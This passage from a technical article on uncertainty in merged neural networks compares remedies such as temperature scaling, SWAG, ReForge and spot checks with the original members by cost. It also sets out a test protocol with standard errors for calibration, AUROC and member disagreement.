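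The merged value is also biased downwards when the members' standard deviations differ. The networks output the logarithm of $\sigma$, so merging gives a geometric mean. For example, values of 0.5 and 8 become 2, whereas the square root of their average variance is 5.7. An engineer merging such models should start both output layers from weights shared across the models, as WARM does with its single output layer, and then check the variance against held-out preferences. Retraining the variance layer after the merge may be safer than averaging it.

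### Keeping the original models for spot checks

Measuring the original models' disagreement in full requires running them. An engineer can deploy the merged model for every input and also run the original models on a small random sample. Suppose the system handles 100,000 inputs and five original models run on 2% of them, which adds 10% to the computation of running the merged model alone. If the original models disagree on 8% of those 2,000 inputs, the standard error of that rate is 0.6 percentage points. A rise in the rate from one month to the next would suggest that the inputs have changed.

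Random checks don't flag disputed cases among the other 98% of inputs. Running the members only where the merged model has low confidence would find some of these cases, but it would miss inputs like the one with logits of +11 and −9, where the merged model is fairly confident. Catching every disputed case requires running at least two members on every input, which at least triples the compute needed to run the merged model alone.

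For merged specialists, the useful comparison is with the specialist for the task at hand, because a traffic-sign specialist's mistakes on satellite photographs don't indicate how uncertain the answer is. For reward models, a developer could score a sample of the policy's responses with the stored members every few hundred steps and apply one of the cautious ensemble rules to that sample. If the merged score rose while the members' scores spread apart, the developer would have reason to stop and investigate, though this check would miss errors that all members share.

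### Comparing the costs

| Remedy | What it recovers | Extra storage | Computation per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| New temperature | Level of confidence | One number per task | 1 run |
| SWAG, 20 deviations and 30 samples | Level, and spread near the average | 21 further copies of the weights | 30 runs |
| ReForge, 10 samples of one matrix | Spread on unusual inputs | One covariance matrix | 1 run, plus 10 of the last few operations |
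| PURM | A learned variance, if it survives | One more output layer | 1 run |
| Five members on 2% of inputs | Full disagreement on those inputs | Five copies of the weights | 1.1 runs on average |

ReForge takes little computation because it samples only one late matrix. Everything before that matrix gives the same result in all ten models, so an efficient implementation computes it once. SWAG changes every layer, so it can't reuse results this way, although for one network on CIFAR-100 about three samples were enough to match SWA's NLL. SWAG saves computation in training. For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, one SWAG run had an NLL of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for three separately trained networks and 0.648 for five.

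### A before-and-after test

An engineer can find out which remedy a merge needs with a few thousand labelled examples. For each task, the engineer can set aside 1,000 to fit temperatures and any sampling variance, and 4,000 for the test. The engineer should also add 4,000 from a changed source, such as another camera or customer group, without fitting anything on them. None of these examples should have been used to choose the members or the merge coefficients.

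On the same test examples, compare:

- each member with its own fitted temperature
- a prediction ensemble that averages the members' probabilities
- the merged model with a temperature inherited from a parent
- the merged model with a newly fitted temperature
- any sampling method under consideration, and random noise with the same number of samples

Accuracy and NLL are worth recording for every entry, along with one measure for each uncertainty signal. The standard errors below assume 80% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.80 and two members that disagree on 8% of inputs.

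| Signal | Measure | Standard error, 500 examples | Standard error, 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Average confidence minus accuracy | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Confidence ranking | AUROC | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Disagreement | Share of inputs on which the members differ | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |

Average confidence minus accuracy shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on the whole, but opposite errors can cancel, so ECE should be recorded too. Small samples inflate ECE. With 15 equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated model that is 80% accurate would still show an ECE of about 0.055 on 500 examples and 0.020 on 4,000. The standard error of AUROC depends mostly on the number of mistakes. A model that is 95% accurate makes only 200 mistakes in 4,000 answers, which raises the standard error to 0.012.

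Results vary between training runs as well as between test examples, as the two copies of Laya that differed only in seed showed. The engineer should therefore repeat the whole procedure, from fine-tuning to merging, with at least five sets of seeds and compare each merged model with the models it was made from.

If the new temperature closes the gap between confidence and accuracy on both the familiar and the changed data, and AUROC holds steady, the merge has changed only the level of confidence and the temperature is enough. If the gap reopens on the changed data, sampling is worth using only if it beats both the temperature and the random noise on that data. If AUROC falls in most of the five repetitions, a new threshold won't fix the review queue. The engineer should then count how many of the merged model's confident mistakes fall on inputs where the members disagree. The members are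 worth running if that share is large. If it is small, even the full ensemble would have missed most of those mistakes.
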